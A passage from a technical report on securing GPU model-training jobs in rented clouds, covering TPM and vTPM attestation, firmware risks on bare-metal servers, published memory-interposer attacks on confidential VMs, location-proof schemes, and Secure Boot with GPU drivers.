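5. The verifier requests a quote and compares the registers with the tenant's policy. If they match, it sends its half to the agent.
6. The agent combines the halves and opens the package.

The split is simple. The tool picks a random V of the same length as K and calculates U:

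```
U = K XOR V       (the tool sends U to the agent and V to the verifier)
K = U XOR V       (the agent recovers K once it has both)
```

Neither half alone reveals anything about K. A node that fails the check never receives V, and an attacker who breaks into only the verifier cannot open the package.

Keylime then requests a new quote every few seconds. These repeated checks can detect changes after boot because Linux can also hash programs and other files as they load and extend the results into PCR 10. Keylime compares these hashes with those of the files the tenant allows. If an intruder runs an unfamiliar program ten days into a training job, the next quote should reveal it, and Keylime can notify the other nodes so that they stop trusting the affected node.

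The check doesn't detect changes made directly in memory, and the intruder has a few seconds to copy a key before anyone reacts. Keeping the list of allowed files up to date is also tedious for teams that change their Python packages every day. A read-only image with a root hash, like AWS's attestable images, would suit a long training run better, with Keylime checking the boot registers.

Some bare-metal services also supply the operating system, often with Kubernetes already installed. Tenants of those services must also get reference values for the kernel from the operator, so they lose part of the benefit.

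### How the evidence differs from a vTPM's

The table compares a physical TPM with the usual vTPM in an ordinary virtual machine, not one protected by encrypted memory.

| | vTPM in an ordinary virtual machine | Physical TPM on a bare-metal node |
|---|---|---|
| Who certified the key | The operator | The maker of the TPM |
| Who supplied the first measured code | The operator | Usually the server's manufacturer; the operator installs and updates it |
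| Whether the firmware is visible | Barely: a version name on Google Cloud, constants on AWS | Yes, as hashes of the code |
| Whether the evidence names a physical machine | No, only a virtual one | It names a TPM; a separate record links the TPM to a server |
| Who can change memory after boot | The tenant's kernel, and anyone who controls the hypervisor | The tenant's kernel, firmware that stays active after boot, and cards with access to memory |
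| What happens when the operator replaces the server | The vTPM can usually follow the virtual machine | The keys stay in the old TPM |

The difference shown in the memory row is the main reason to choose bare metal. There is no hypervisor that could read the dataset key from memory after a valid quote, so an attacker beneath the kernel would have to go through the firmware or a card. The tenant's kernel can restrict the cards by turning on the IOMMU, a part of the processor that limits which memory each card may reach. Fast networking needs the cards to reach some memory, so the tenant can narrow this access but not remove it.

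Replacing a server is harder with a physical TPM. Oracle's *Shielded Instances* warns that Oracle has no copy of the secrets a tenant stores in a bare-metal server's TPM, so a tenant that moves to another server must set up its software again for the new TPM. Large training clusters regularly replace failed nodes, so a tenant should keep checkpoint keys on a key server and treat each replacement as a new machine that has to pass the full check.

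The August 2026 flaws in the TPM reference code affected AMD and Intel products too, so the tenant should also check the TPM's firmware version. The maker's certificate often includes this version.

### What stays in the operator's hands

Almost every server has a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer on the main board. The operator uses it to switch the server on and off, watch its console and install firmware, even if the operating system has crashed. According to NVIDIA's *Overview*, NICo blocks the tenant from reaching the BMC, both from inside the server and over the network. This is sensible because a tenant with access could plant something there for the next one, but it also prevents the tenant from inspecting the BMC.

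A training script can easily leak secrets by accident through the serial console. NICo copies each server's console output into the operator's logging system, where staff can search it, so a script that prints a cloud credential to the console gives it to the operator.

The network card is often a computer too. Many AI clouds use NVIDIA's BlueField cards, called data processing units (DPUs), which run their own operating system. With NICo, the operator installs the card's operating system and all its firmware. NICo can't apply measured boot to these cards because they have no TPM. NVIDIA is extending this approach with BlueField Astra, in which the DPU also controls the cards that carry traffic between GPU servers. Tenants cannot change the DPU's policies.

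A tenant should treat these cards as part of an untrusted network. CoreWeave writes that software on its DPUs can take over jobs such as firewalling and encryption. That saves processor time, but a card that encrypts data receives it unencrypted. The tenant should therefore encrypt checkpoints and datasets on the main processor before they reach the card.

The operator also decides when firmware changes. According to NVIDIA's *Day 0 / Day 1 / Day 2 Lifecycle*, NICo updates firmware through the management network without interrupting tenants. The tenant may notice only at the next restart, when PCR 0 has a new value, sealed disk keys stay locked and the verifier rejects the node. If a power failure restarts a whole cluster after an update, every node could fail at once. Tenants have good reason to ask the operator for advance notice of firmware updates and for the new reference values.

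Finally, the operator keeps the record of which TPM is in which server, so a tenant who gets the fingerprints for step 2 from the operator is trusting that record. *Proof of Cloud* describes an attack in which a malicious host passes the verifier's requests to the TPM of a different, uncompromised machine. The quote that comes back is real, but it shows a clean boot on the wrong server. The same attack might be possible on a rented node if altered firmware or a dishonest operator presents a fake TPM that forwards commands to another machine.

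Some server manufacturers issue a platform certificate, which links a TPM's endorsement key to a particular server's model and serial number. The tenant can then rely on the manufacturer, instead of the operator, to identify which TPM belongs to which server. The certificate doesn't prove which building the server is in or that nobody has tampered with the board.

Newer GPU systems extend the problem from one server to a whole rack. In NVIDIA's rack-scale machines, separate switch trays connect the GPUs, and each tray has its own processor and firmware. The tray's BMC and switch firmware sign their own reports with keys that chain back to an NVIDIA certificate authority. A TPM in the tray records measurements of the core UEFI firmware in PCR 0 and of security settings in PCR 7, according to NVIDIA's *TPM Measurements*. NVIDIA's *TPM Certificates* states that the company installs that TPM's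 attestation key before delivery. A quote from the tenant's server doesn't cover the switch trays, so the tenant would need the operator to pass on the trays' reports.

### Firmware left by earlier tenants

A rented server may have had dozens of previous renters with direct control of its hardware, as Eclypsium's *The Missing Security Primer for Bare Metal Cloud Services* (2019) pointed out. Wiping the disks between rentals removes their files but not any changes they made to the firmware.

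Eclypsium, a firmware security company, tested this on IBM's SoftLayer cloud and named the attack Cloudborne. Its researchers rented a server, changed a single bit in the BMC's firmware as a harmless marker, and added a user account to the BMC. They returned the server and later rented the same one again. IBM's cleaning process had deleted the account but left the altered firmware in place, so a real attacker could have left a backdoor the same way.

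SecurityWeek reported that Eclypsium chose SoftLayer because its logistics made the test simple, and that Eclypsium believed many other providers had the same problem. IBM responded by reflashing the firmware. But on February 26, 2019, Eclypsium told Tech Monitor that it still had unauthorised access to a machine in IBM's cloud.

The finding is more than seven years old, so it is weak evidence of how well IBM or anyone else cleans servers now. But it shows a limit of the TPM that still applies. The standard registers record the main processor's boot, not the firmware in the BMC, so a quote from the SoftLayer server could have looked normal. NVIDIA likewise warns that measured boot is unsuitable for monitoring firmware outside UEFI. The tenant would see a change in PCR 0 only if the attacker also used the BMC to replace the UEFI firmware.

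### How operators clean a server now

Operators have since automated much of the cleaning. When a tenant returns a server, NICo moves it off the tenant's network, as NVIDIA's *Tenant Lifecycle Cleanup* explains, and then works through a sequence that includes these steps:

1. Erase the drives with their built-in secure erase commands.
2. Verify the setting that tells the firmware to overwrite memory at the next start.
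3. Reset the InfiniBand cards, which connect the servers in many training clusters.
4. Clear the TPM, if the server's management interface supports this.
5. Check the server's boot measurements again.

Because step 4 doesn't work on every server, a tenant that has stored secrets in the TPM should clear it before returning the machine. Clearing removes the tenant's keys but leaves the endorsement key, so the operator's list of TPMs stays correct.

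In step 5, the server boots a small image from the operator and sends its register values to NICo. If these don't match an approved set, the server doesn't get the certificates it needs to rejoin the pool. It retries once a minute for up to ten years, so in practice an engineer has to intervene.

NICo's approved values come from the first servers the operator installed, on the assumption that those servers were clean. This is somewhat better than Google's baseline for virtual machines, because NICo compares each server with others of the same model and not just with its own past measurements. But the operator can also set NICo to approve every server automatically, or turn measured boot off. NVIDIA documents a command for automatic approval that makes setup easier, but warns that it enforces no particular register values. A tenant can't tell from the outside which of these settings an operator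 uses.

On AWS, the Nitro Security Chip keeps tenants from changing the main board's firmware. When a tenant launches a bare-metal instance, the server usually goes through a full boot and verifies all its hardware and firmware, which AWS says can take 20 minutes or more. AWS receives the result of this verification, but the tenant does not.

A tenant that checks the server itself on arrival depends less on the operator. It should keep the new node on an isolated network, without credentials, until the node passes. The check would catch altered UEFI firmware if the reference values are good. The tenant still has to ask how the operator cleans the BMC and the cards, and rely on the answer.

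### Which GPU clouds offer a physical TPM

The method needs a TPM that the tenant can access. As of December 2026, none of the four large providers compared here clearly documents a maker-certified TPM for tenants of its bare-metal GPU servers.

| Provider | What tenants get on bare-metal GPU servers |
|---|---|
| Oracle | A physical TPM on some servers without GPUs; unclear for GPU servers |
| CoreWeave | No documented TPM for tenants; hardware-based attestation in development |
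| Google Cloud | A vTPM on the A4X Max and A5X; no documented details of how it works |
| AWS | No NitroTPM |

Oracle comes closest, with a hardware TPM and Secure Boot on supported bare-metal machines. It leaves measured boot on those machines to open-source tools, which suits a tenant who wants to run Keylime. But its list of supported machines includes no GPU models. *Class AmdMilanBmGpuPlatformConfig*, a page in Oracle's programming documentation, has a TPM setting for a bare-metal server with A100 GPUs. That setting comes from a template shared by many machine types, and Oracle notes that each type accepts only some of the options and returns an error for the rest. A tenant could check whether the A100 server accepts the setting by requesting one with the TPM turned on. Oracle also doesn't support custom images on its shielded machines, so the tenant would have to start from one of Oracle's.

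CoreWeave wrote in December 2025 that it was developing a framework to validate every layer from firmware to running software, using hardware-based attestation across processors, GPUs and DPUs. It gave no date and did not say whether tenants would receive the attestation evidence or only CoreWeave's assurance.

In May 2026, Google's documentation listed vTPM support for only two bare-metal machine types, the A4X Max, which has four NVIDIA B300 GPUs, and the C4A, which has none. By December, it also listed the newer A5X, which has four Rubin GPUs. A vTPM on a server without a hypervisor presumably runs on separate hardware that Google controls. That would keep its keys away from an intruder in the tenant's operating system, but Google doesn't say where the vTPM runs or who certifies it. Until it does, a tenant should assume that the vTPM's quote is Google's own statement, as it is on a virtual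 machine.

AWS's *Amazon EC2 Now Supports NitroTPM and UEFI Secure Boot* excluded bare metal when NitroTPM launched in 2022, and the exclusion still stands. A July 2026 version of AWS's *Requirements for using NitroTPM with Amazon EC2 instances*, written for its European Sovereign Cloud, limits NitroTPM to a list of "virtualized" instance types. The list includes P5 and P6 GPU instances and AWS's own Trn2 training machines, but not the older P4. A training tenant who wants TPM evidence on AWS therefore has to run under AWS's hypervisor.

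Smaller GPU clouds that rent out standard servers may be a better place to find a physical TPM. NVIDIA's list of machines tested with NICo includes its DGX H100 and GB200 systems, and NICo's measured boot needs a TPM in every server. The tenant's kernel runs directly on the hardware, so it should normally be able to use the TPM unless the operator has hidden it.

A tenant can rent a single node to check for a physical TPM before signing a long contract. On Linux, a usable TPM normally appears as `/dev/tpmrm0`. The tenant can then check who issued the certificate for its endorsement key. A name such as Infineon or Nuvoton suggests a physical chip, whereas NitroTPM, a virtual TPM, has the manufacturer ID "AMZN".

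## Whether hardware attestation holds against an operator with physical access

Confidential VMs and bare-metal nodes both make a tenant less dependent on the operator's software, but the server is still in the operator's building, where someone who can open the case can attack the hardware directly.

A bare-metal node by itself offers little protection against an operator with physical access. Its physical TPM records how the machine booted, so its quotes stay the same if somebody reads the memory a week later. Confidential VMs should offer more protection because the processor encrypts what it writes to memory, but in September and October 2025, two research groups published three attacks that get around this encryption with cheap equipment.

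### Three attacks through the memory slots

All three attacks use an interposer, a small device that fits between a memory module and its slot. Researchers had attacked the connection between processor and memory before, for example in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (Lee, Jung and colleagues), but estimates had put the cost of the equipment at about $170,000.

Two of the 2025 attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, work on servers with DDR4 memory, an older generation. WireTap targets SGX, an Intel technology that protects part of a program instead of a whole virtual machine. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, reports that WireTap extracted an SGX attestation key in under 45 minutes with less than $1,000 of hardware. Battering RAM affects both SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP, and lets an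 attacker corrupt encrypted memory or restore old contents, according to The Hacker News (2025). KU Leuven, where researchers developed Battering RAM, says the device costs less than 50 euros.

The third attack, *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), matters most to a training tenant because it works on DDR5 memory, which recent TDX servers use. The researchers built their equipment for under $1,000 from second-hand parts. On Intel servers, they extracted the key that certifies a machine's attestation keys, even though Intel's checks rated those machines as fully up to date. On AMD's Zen 5 processors, they extracted only signing keys that a program was using inside a confidential VM. A vTPM in encrypted memory also signs with a key held there, so a similar attack could presumably extract that key.

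The attacker also needs control of the host's operating system kernel, as Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) points out. Published estimates of the time needed range from three to about 15 minutes.

On some older AMD servers, an attacker doesn't need physical access. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, used only software to extract the root attestation secret of the EPYC Milan series, AMD's first SEV-SNP processors. They could then forge attestation reports for any firmware version.

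### The chip makers' reply

Intel and AMD both responded to TEE.fail on October 28, 2025. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists 4th and 5th generation Xeon Scalable and Xeon 6 processors as the relevant DDR5 platforms and repeats Intel's position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that AMD plans no mitigations because it also considers these attacks out of scope.

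The chip makers had excluded these physical attacks from their threat models before anyone published them, so their reply is consistent. The exclusion is still awkward for tenants who bought a confidential VM to protect themselves from the operator, because they still have to trust the operator's physical security, even though they no longer have to trust its hypervisor.

The weakness arises because server processors, by design, encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted value. Intel's earlier SGX for PCs avoided this but supported only 512 MB of encrypted memory, and Chuang and colleagues write that Intel changed the design to support up to 1 TB. Intel has indicated that a microcode update cannot fix the encryption engine, so servers already in data centres will probably stay vulnerable until operators replace them. In *TEE Anchor*,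 Sakurai (2026) considers waiting for a robust hardware fix unrealistic.

Some Intel processors have a stronger mode that stores a short cryptographic check with each block of memory, so the processor can detect changes to the block (Intel, 2026). This should help against tampering, but it probably wouldn't stop TEE.fail, which only needs to read memory. Intel's list of inputs to the check includes no counter to show freshness, so an attacker might still be able to put an old block and its old check back at the same address undetected. The mode also takes space from the memory's error correction, which is a real drawback for a training job that runs for weeks.

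### What a stolen attestation key can vouch for

An attacker who opens one server endangers the jobs running on it. A stolen attestation key can endanger jobs on other servers too, because its holder can sign a report for a computer that has no protection:

```
Forged report:  R = Sign(stolen key, approved measurements || H(attacker's key))
```

An attacker who has extracted an attestation key from one server can use it to sign a report for a fake machine. The report passes the verifier's checks, so the verifier sends the dataset key to a computer where the attacker can read it. The attacker still has to get the fake machine into the training job, perhaps with a stolen cloud login or help from somebody at the operator. But the attacker never has to touch the tenant's own servers, because the attestation key can come from a server bought second-hand and opened at home.

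A forged processor report also undermines the GPU's report, because a client like CENSUS's relies on the processor's report when it accepts the GPU's token. Chuang and colleagues demonstrated this by presenting an NVIDIA attestation from another computer as their own while running the workload without protection.

Blockchain networks dealt with the problem first, because some let anyone with a valid report join. The WireTap researchers used a forged report to join a test network run by one of these, Secret Network, and received a secret that its members share. According to the Ritual engineer, every network that published a response either already had other entry controls or added them.

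The chip maker's certificate for a stolen key identifies the processor the key came from. A verifier that accepts only listed processors will therefore reject a report forged with that key, unless the attacker took the key from a listed machine.

### Data Center Execution Assurance

*Proof of Cloud* proposes Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA), which adds evidence about where the machine is. The processor's report shows what is running, and a TPM or vTPM certified by the cloud provider shows that the machine belongs to that provider. This could help the owner of a licensed dataset, for example, check whether a training company's virtual machine is at Google.

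DCEA has two settings. In the first, the provider runs the hypervisor and the vTPM as usual. The confidential VM obtains a TDX report and a vTPM quote, which should describe the same boot. *Proof of Cloud* pairs the registers roughly like this:

| TDX register | Matching vTPM registers |
|---|---|
| MRTD | PCR 0 |
| RTMR0 | PCR 1 and PCR 7 |
| RTMR1 | PCR 2 to PCR 5 |
| RTMR2 | PCR 8 to PCR 15 |

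The boot measurements may not match directly because the two systems group boot events differently, so a program has to rebuild them from the event log before comparing them. The comparison fails if the quote came from a machine that booted different software. The program can run inside the confidential VM and output only a yes or no, so the verifier doesn't learn the cloud region from the vTPM's certificate.

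In the second setting, somebody other than the provider rents a bare-metal server and runs confidential VMs on it. The verifier then has no reason to trust the hypervisor or its vTPM, so the evidence starts from the physical TPM:

1. Intel TXT measures the hypervisor and the vTPM program as they start, and records the results in PCR 17 and PCR 18 of the physical TPM.
2. The vTPM creates an attestation key that works only while those two registers hold approved values. The physical TPM signs a hash of the public half.
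3. The confidential VM puts the same hash in its TDX report.
4. The verifier checks all the signatures, the nonce, the matching hashes and the approved values.

With *vAK* for the vTPM's attestation key, the verifier ends up with three linked statements:

```
TDX report:   R = Sign(Intel-certified key, RTMRs || H(vAK))
Binding:      B = Sign(physical TPM's key, H(vAK))
vTPM quote:   Q = Sign(vAK, PCRs || nonce)
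```

If someone alters the hypervisor, PCR 17 or PCR 18 changes and the vTPM can no longer use its key. If a hostile host forwards TPM requests to another server, the hashes or the measurements should fail to match.

*Proof of Cloud* backs this with a formal proof that the protocol behaves like an ideal confidential machine that can prove its location, even when an attacker controls all the host software. Its experiments measured speed. Across 500 runs each, a quote took about 0.55 seconds from a physical TPM and 0.3 seconds from a vTPM. The whole check took roughly 0.6 seconds, which is negligible for a training node that needs checking when it joins the job.

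### Where the repair falls short

The proof assumes that nobody can forge a hardware signature, but TEE.fail made this possible. An attacker could extract an Intel key at home and rent a genuine server in the provider's data centre. The attacker could then use the stolen key to sign a TDX report containing the hash of the server's vTPM key, and get the quote and the binding from the server itself. If the server runs the approved software, every comparison could succeed.

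Matching PCR values don't prevent this forgery because, as *Proof of Cloud* acknowledges, two servers with the same software produce the same values. The design relies on the TPM's certificate and the processor's identifier to tell machines apart. To catch the forgery, the verifier would also need a list of which processor belongs with which TPM, and the provider would have to supply it.

Few tenants could use DCEA. Of the clouds the researchers compared, only Google supported both settings with TDX. Azure nominally supported the first setting, but Suzaki found its runtime registers filled with zeros, so there was nothing to compare. SEV-SNP has no runtime registers. The bare-metal TDX servers that *Proof of Cloud* cites belong to Google's general-purpose family, so the results don't show that DCEA works on a GPU training server.

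If the verifier needs a list of processors, the provider could sign one. Intel has proposed this as Platform Ownership Endorsement (POE), a signed statement that a particular processor belongs to a named owner. The verifier compares the identifier in that statement with the one in the TDX report. Sakurai's TEE Anchor does much the same for Intel, AMD and Arm processors, and adds about five milliseconds to a check. AMD instead offers cloud providers a signing key issued to a single provider, so that the report itself identifies whose machine it came from.

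These statements are simpler than DCEA and work better against a key stolen from somebody else's server, but they give no evidence about the hypervisor and can go out of date. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, warn that a dishonest data centre operator could carry an endorsed server out of the building and keep producing valid evidence until the endorsement expired or the provider updated its inventory. Intel's software gives endorsements a default lifetime of five years, although the draft standard by Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney (2026), *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*, recommends shorter periods.

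### Trusting the building but not the software

DCEA assumes that the provider guards its buildings and issues certificates honestly, but not that it runs trustworthy software. These assumptions are compatible because, in a large company, the people who guard the buildings and issue certificates are not the people who run the software. An attacker can break into a hypervisor remotely, but attaching an interposer requires someone in the room. *Proof of Cloud* also relies on the provider's concern for its reputation, which should deter tampering as it deters forged quotes.

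The combination makes sense in the bare-metal setting because different companies run the hypervisor and own the building, and the hypervisor cannot access the keys in the physical TPM.

The evidence of location is much weaker in the managed setting because it comes from an ordinary vTPM. Someone who takes over the hypervisor could use a copied key to make a machine elsewhere appear to be in the data centre. *Proof of Cloud* concedes that this setting rests on the provider's "operational integrity". The tenant loses nothing by adding the check, since the TDX report is still there if the vTPM's evidence is false, but shouldn't count it as independent evidence.

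### Who can reach the server

Whether this matters to a tenant depends mostly on who could physically reach the servers it rents, and in a large cloud few of the six adversaries could.

| Adversary | Physical access to the tenant's server |
|---|---|
| Intruder inside the guest | No |
| Tenant's own administrator | No |
| Another tenant | No |
| Outsider who controls the hypervisor | No, but already has the software control that TEE.fail also needs |
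| Operator employee | Only some, such as the technicians who repair servers |
| State that compels the operator | Yes, through the operator's staff |

Any of them could still buy a server of the same type and steal its key. A list of accepted processors counters this attack, and a tenant that rents the same nodes for months can make its own by recording each processor's identifier when the node arrives and refusing new ones until it has confirmed them with the operator. The list is only as reliable as that first check, so the tenant can't use it to detect an operator that lies about where the machines are.

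Technicians are the hardest employees to guard against. Google's data centres have armed guards, biometric locks and six layers of physical access control, according to the Ritual engineer, but these are mainly meant to keep outsiders away. A technician is allowed inside and may replace memory modules as part of the job. To carry out TEE.fail, the technician would also need control of the host's kernel, which usually means help from a second insider or an outside hacker. Such a conspiracy seems unlikely for most training jobs but is easier to imagine for a model worth billions of dollars.

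A state would probably choose a quieter method. The engineer points to US national security letters, which the government uses to demand records and forbid the company to tell its customer, and counts more than 11,000 of them in 2023. Demanding records is much less intrusive than ordering a company to attach equipment to a running server, so the figure is weak evidence of how often a state would go that far. But a state with power over both the operator's staff and its signing keys could defeat the processor's encryption and obtain a false statement of location. Dionna Glaze, who worked on Google's confidential VM firmware, argues that the technology's real value is to make compelled disclosure too expensive, and that removing the host from the trust boundary altogether is a bad goal.

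Smaller GPU clouds should be assessed separately. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach describe hardware that one company makes, another houses, a third manages, and further intermediaries rent out. Each company may have people who can open the rack, and the tenant may have a contract with only one of these companies. Before sending valuable weights to such a cloud, a tenant should find out who owns the building, who services the servers, and whether anyone records when a case is opened.

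## Using a virtual TPM in a GPU training job

Most training teams are much more likely to face a stolen login or an unpatched driver than a technician with an interposer. An ordinary vTPM can help against the first two threats if the rented machine has one and the tenant's keys depend on what it records.

### Training machines that support a vTPM

All three large clouds offer a vTPM on their main training machines. The table combines a July 2026 list from AWS with documentation from Microsoft and Google Cloud.

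| Cloud | Training machines with a vTPM | Unsupported or missing from the list |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | P5, P5e, P5en, P6-B200, P6-B300, P6e-GB200, Trn2, Trn2u | P4, Trn1, Trn3 |
| Azure | ND family | NDasrA100_v4, NDm_A100_v4 |
| Google Cloud | A2, A3, A4 and A4X virtual machines; A4X Max as bare metal | No exceptions listed for GPU virtual machines |

The main gap in vTPM support is on machines with the A100, an older NVIDIA training GPU. AWS's P4 and both of Azure's A100 training series lack a vTPM, while Google offers one on its A2 machines, which use the same chip. New machines can also launch before they support a vTPM. The P6e-GB200 was missing from AWS's list of instances that support a vTPM in April 2026 and appeared on it by July.

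Tenants should test whether the vTPM works on Azure's newest GPU machines before relying on it. Trusted Launch requires a Generation 2 machine, and Microsoft lists the ND GB300 v6 as one. But the GB300 pairs its GPUs with Arm processors, and Microsoft doesn't allow Trusted Launch on Arm nodes in Azure Kubernetes Service (AKS). A team that trains through AKS could therefore lose the vTPM when it upgrades to the GB300.

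On AWS, the tenant also has to prepare an image, because AWS supplies no ready-made Linux image with NitroTPM turned on. Canonical's *Use UEFI Secure Boot and TPM on Ubuntu-based EC2 instances* describes how tenants register their own copy of Ubuntu with UEFI boot and TPM 2.0 support selected.

### Why Secure Boot rejects GPU drivers

A GPU driver on Linux includes kernel modules, pieces of code that load into the kernel and run with its privileges. Secure Boot requires a trusted signature on each module. *How to enable Secure Boot for your AI workloads* (Strzelczyk and Eidelman, 2025) explains that operating system vendors sign the modules they ship, but GPU drivers usually come from elsewhere. A tool called DKMS often compiles the driver on the machine itself, which leaves the driver without a trusted signature. NVIDIA's *System Capabilities Supported by vGPU* tells Linux users to sign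 the driver or turn Secure Boot off.

Google documents the most complete way to keep Secure Boot on. Ubuntu users can install drivers already signed by Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu. On Debian, Red Hat, Rocky Linux and Ubuntu, tenants can also sign the driver themselves. Google Cloud's *Install GPU drivers* includes a script that automates this in about 20 minutes:

1. It creates a signing key and a matching certificate.
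2. It starts a temporary machine with Secure Boot off. This machine needs no GPU.
3. It installs the driver there and signs the driver's modules.
4. It makes a disk image from that machine and adds the certificate to the image's Secure Boot allow list.
5. The tenant starts its training machines from the image with Secure Boot on.

The private signing key needs careful protection, because anyone who steals it can sign a malicious module that every machine started from the image will accept. Google's sample command for creating a certificate by hand makes it valid for 36,500 days, or about 100 years, so after a theft the tenant would have to rebuild the image with a new certificate rather than wait for the old one to expire.

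On Azure, whether a GPU driver works with Secure Boot depends on the Linux distribution. On Ubuntu, drivers signed by Canonical work with it. For a driver from another source, the tenant must add a Machine Owner Key, an extra signing key that the boot software will trust, according to Microsoft's *Install NVIDIA GPU drivers on N-series VMs running Linux*. On other Linux systems, Microsoft tells tenants to turn Secure Boot off before they install the CUDA driver, which training software uses. Microsoft also says that the Azure extension that installs GPU drivers automatically doesn't support Secure Boot.

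Azure Kubernetes Service (AKS) normally installs the GPU driver on each node. Tenants who want Secure Boot on those nodes have to skip that step and supply a signed driver themselves. One option is NVIDIA's GPU Operator, which manages drivers across a Kubernetes cluster and can install Canonical's signed versions. But NVIDIA's *Installing Precompiled and Canonical Signed Drivers on Ubuntu 20.04 and 22.04* lists only driver branches 470, 510 and 515, while Google Cloud recommends branch 580 for every GPU it rents. Tenants should check that a signed package exists for the branch they need before choosing this method.

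Amazon Linux 2023 leaves Secure Boot off by default. According to AWS's *UEFI Secure Boot on AL2023* (2026), when Secure Boot is on, the system accepts only kernel modules that Amazon has signed, unless the tenant enrols its own keys. The installation steps in AWS's *NVIDIA drivers* don't mention Secure Boot, and NVIDIA's *Amazon Linux* describes a DKMS version of the driver. A tenant who wants both Secure Boot and the NVIDIA driver should expect to sign the driver and test the result.

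The conflict matters less on AWS than on Azure or Google Cloud. An AWS KMS policy can check PCR 4 and PCR 12 with Secure Boot off, and if the driver is part of an attestable image, the image's hash covers it even if the driver is unsigned. Azure's built-in attestation fails whenever Secure Boot is off. On Google Cloud, the driver usually loads after the kernel, so the automatic baseline comparison would miss a replaced driver, which leaves Secure Boot as the main built-in check on it.

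### A 64-node job with encrypted checkpoints

Suppose a tenant rents 64 P5 nodes on AWS, each with eight GPUs. The job saves a checkpoint to object storage every few hours, and the tenant wants only nodes that booted an approved image to be able to decrypt it. This example uses AWS because its key service can check the attestation itself.

The tenant first builds an attestable image that contains the operating system, the training program and the GPU driver, but no keys. For P5 nodes, the image must also include Fabric Manager, NVIDIA software that works with the fast links between a server's GPUs.

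The driver must be installed during the build, because a driver installed at startup runs with the kernel's privileges but does not appear in the boot measurements. Installing it at startup is a common shortcut. Google's sample startup script, for example, downloads the latest installer when a machine first boots.

If the image also locks out the tenant's own staff, as AWS's *Isolate data from your own operators* suggests for highly sensitive data, nobody can log in to diagnose a crashed training run. The image therefore needs to send its logs elsewhere, and the team should check that they contain no secrets.

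The build produces the expected PCR 4 value, called A here. A colleague who doesn't launch training nodes writes A into the policy for the KMS key and requires PCR 12 to be all zeros. Saving and loading a checkpoint then works like this:

1. A node sends KMS an attestation document and asks for a new data key.
2. KMS checks the document against the policy. It returns one copy of the data key that only this node can open and another copy encrypted under the KMS key.
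3. The node encrypts the checkpoint with the data key and stores the second copy beside it.
4. After a crash, each node sends the stored copy back to KMS with a fresh attestation document.
5. KMS releases the data key to the nodes that match the policy, and they load the checkpoint.

All 64 nodes boot the same image, so one value covers them all. Using a new data key for each checkpoint limits the damage if an intruder copies one key from memory.

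### Replacing a node

A few days into the run, a GPU on node 17 fails, and the tenant starts a replacement from the same image. The new node's vTPM has different keys, but KMS accepts it because the policy specifies an image, not a particular machine.

This wouldn't work if node 17 had sealed the checkpoint key to its own vTPM. AWS doesn't include NitroTPM's state in disk snapshots or exported images, so the key would be lost with the node. The spare's machine type also has to support NitroTPM, which rules out a P4.

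### Updating the driver and blocking the old image

GPU drivers need security fixes like any other kernel code. In May 2025, AWS's *ALAS2023NVIDIA-2025-069* (2025) announced a fix for a flaw in NVIDIA's Linux driver that could let an attacker without special privileges gain them. The advisory gives a one-line update command. An attestable image would lose that update at the next restart, so the tenant goes through these steps instead:

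1. The tenant builds an image with the fixed driver and gets a new PCR 4 value, B.
2. It boots one test node, runs a short training job and confirms that the node reports B.
3. It adds B to the policy next to A.
4. It pauses the job after a checkpoint and restarts all 64 nodes from the new image.
5. It removes A from the policy.

| Stage | PCR 4 values in the policy | Old image | New image |
|---|---|---|---|
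| Before the update | A | Gets keys | Refused |
| During the changeover | A and B | Gets keys | Gets keys |
| Afterwards | B | Refused | Gets keys |

If the team forgets step 3, KMS refuses every node and 512 GPUs sit idle until somebody edits the policy. Forgetting step 5 is more dangerous because everything appears to work. An insider could start the old image, exploit the driver flaw and copy the checkpoint keys.

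A team may reasonably want to keep the old image available for a few days in case the new driver slows the job down. When it adds B, it should set a date for removing A. It can also reduce disruptive changes by using NVIDIA's long-term driver branch, though each security fix still needs a new image. Google Cloud says this branch has three years of support, compared with up to one year for the production branch.

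### When PCR 7 changes by itself

The AWS example avoids PCR 7, but many tenants on Azure and Google Cloud will check it. They could mistake Microsoft's replacement of its Secure Boot certificates for an attack. Google's signing instructions now put both the 2011 and the 2023 certificates on the image's allow list. An image built with only the older certificates has a different list, and therefore a different PCR 7 value, even if the kernel and driver are the same.

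This is more confusing in a cluster because nodes can differ in age. On Azure, an old node may still have the 2011 list while a replacement started this month has the new one. A verifier that accepts only the old node's PCR 7 value would reject the healthy replacement. The tenant should test both kinds of node, accept both values during the changeover, and remove the old value once no old nodes remain.

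Amazon Linux uses its own keys and trusts no other vendor's by default, so Microsoft's change shouldn't affect it. But updates to its kernel or bootloader packages automatically add revoked software to the machine's deny list. PCR 7 normally covers that list, so a routine update could also change the PCR 7 value at the next boot.

### The same job on Google Cloud

On Google Cloud, the tenant would run its own key server and check each node's quote against values from a test machine. The tenant would also have to add a read-only file system with a root hash for the boot measurements to cover the driver and training code, as they do on AWS.

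Google's automatic monitoring is a weak substitute in a cluster. It keeps a separate baseline for each of the 64 nodes, so someone has to approve 64 new baselines after a kernel update. Most teams would probably script the approvals, but a script that accepts whatever each node last booted provides little protection against tampering.

Strzelczyk and Eidelman, who work at Google, wrote in July 2025 that Shielded VM was the only major cloud product of its kind that could track changes beyond the initial boot without extra tools. This tracking is more useful for servers that restart often than for training nodes. Two months after their post, AWS released instance attestation, which can check a node at its first boot.

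### Five attacks on the cluster

The table compares the 64-node design with a cluster on Google Cloud's default settings (Secure Boot off, integrity monitoring on). In the default cluster, any program with a node's cloud credentials can fetch the checkpoint key.

| Event | 64-node design | Default settings |
|---|---|---|
| A thief steals a node's cloud credentials | Stopped | Not stopped |
| Somebody alters the image before launch | Stopped | Not stopped; the altered image becomes the baseline |
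| Somebody changes the kernel command line | Stopped | Probably unnoticed |
| An intruder gains root access after boot | Not stopped | Not stopped |
| The operator is hostile | Not stopped | Not stopped |

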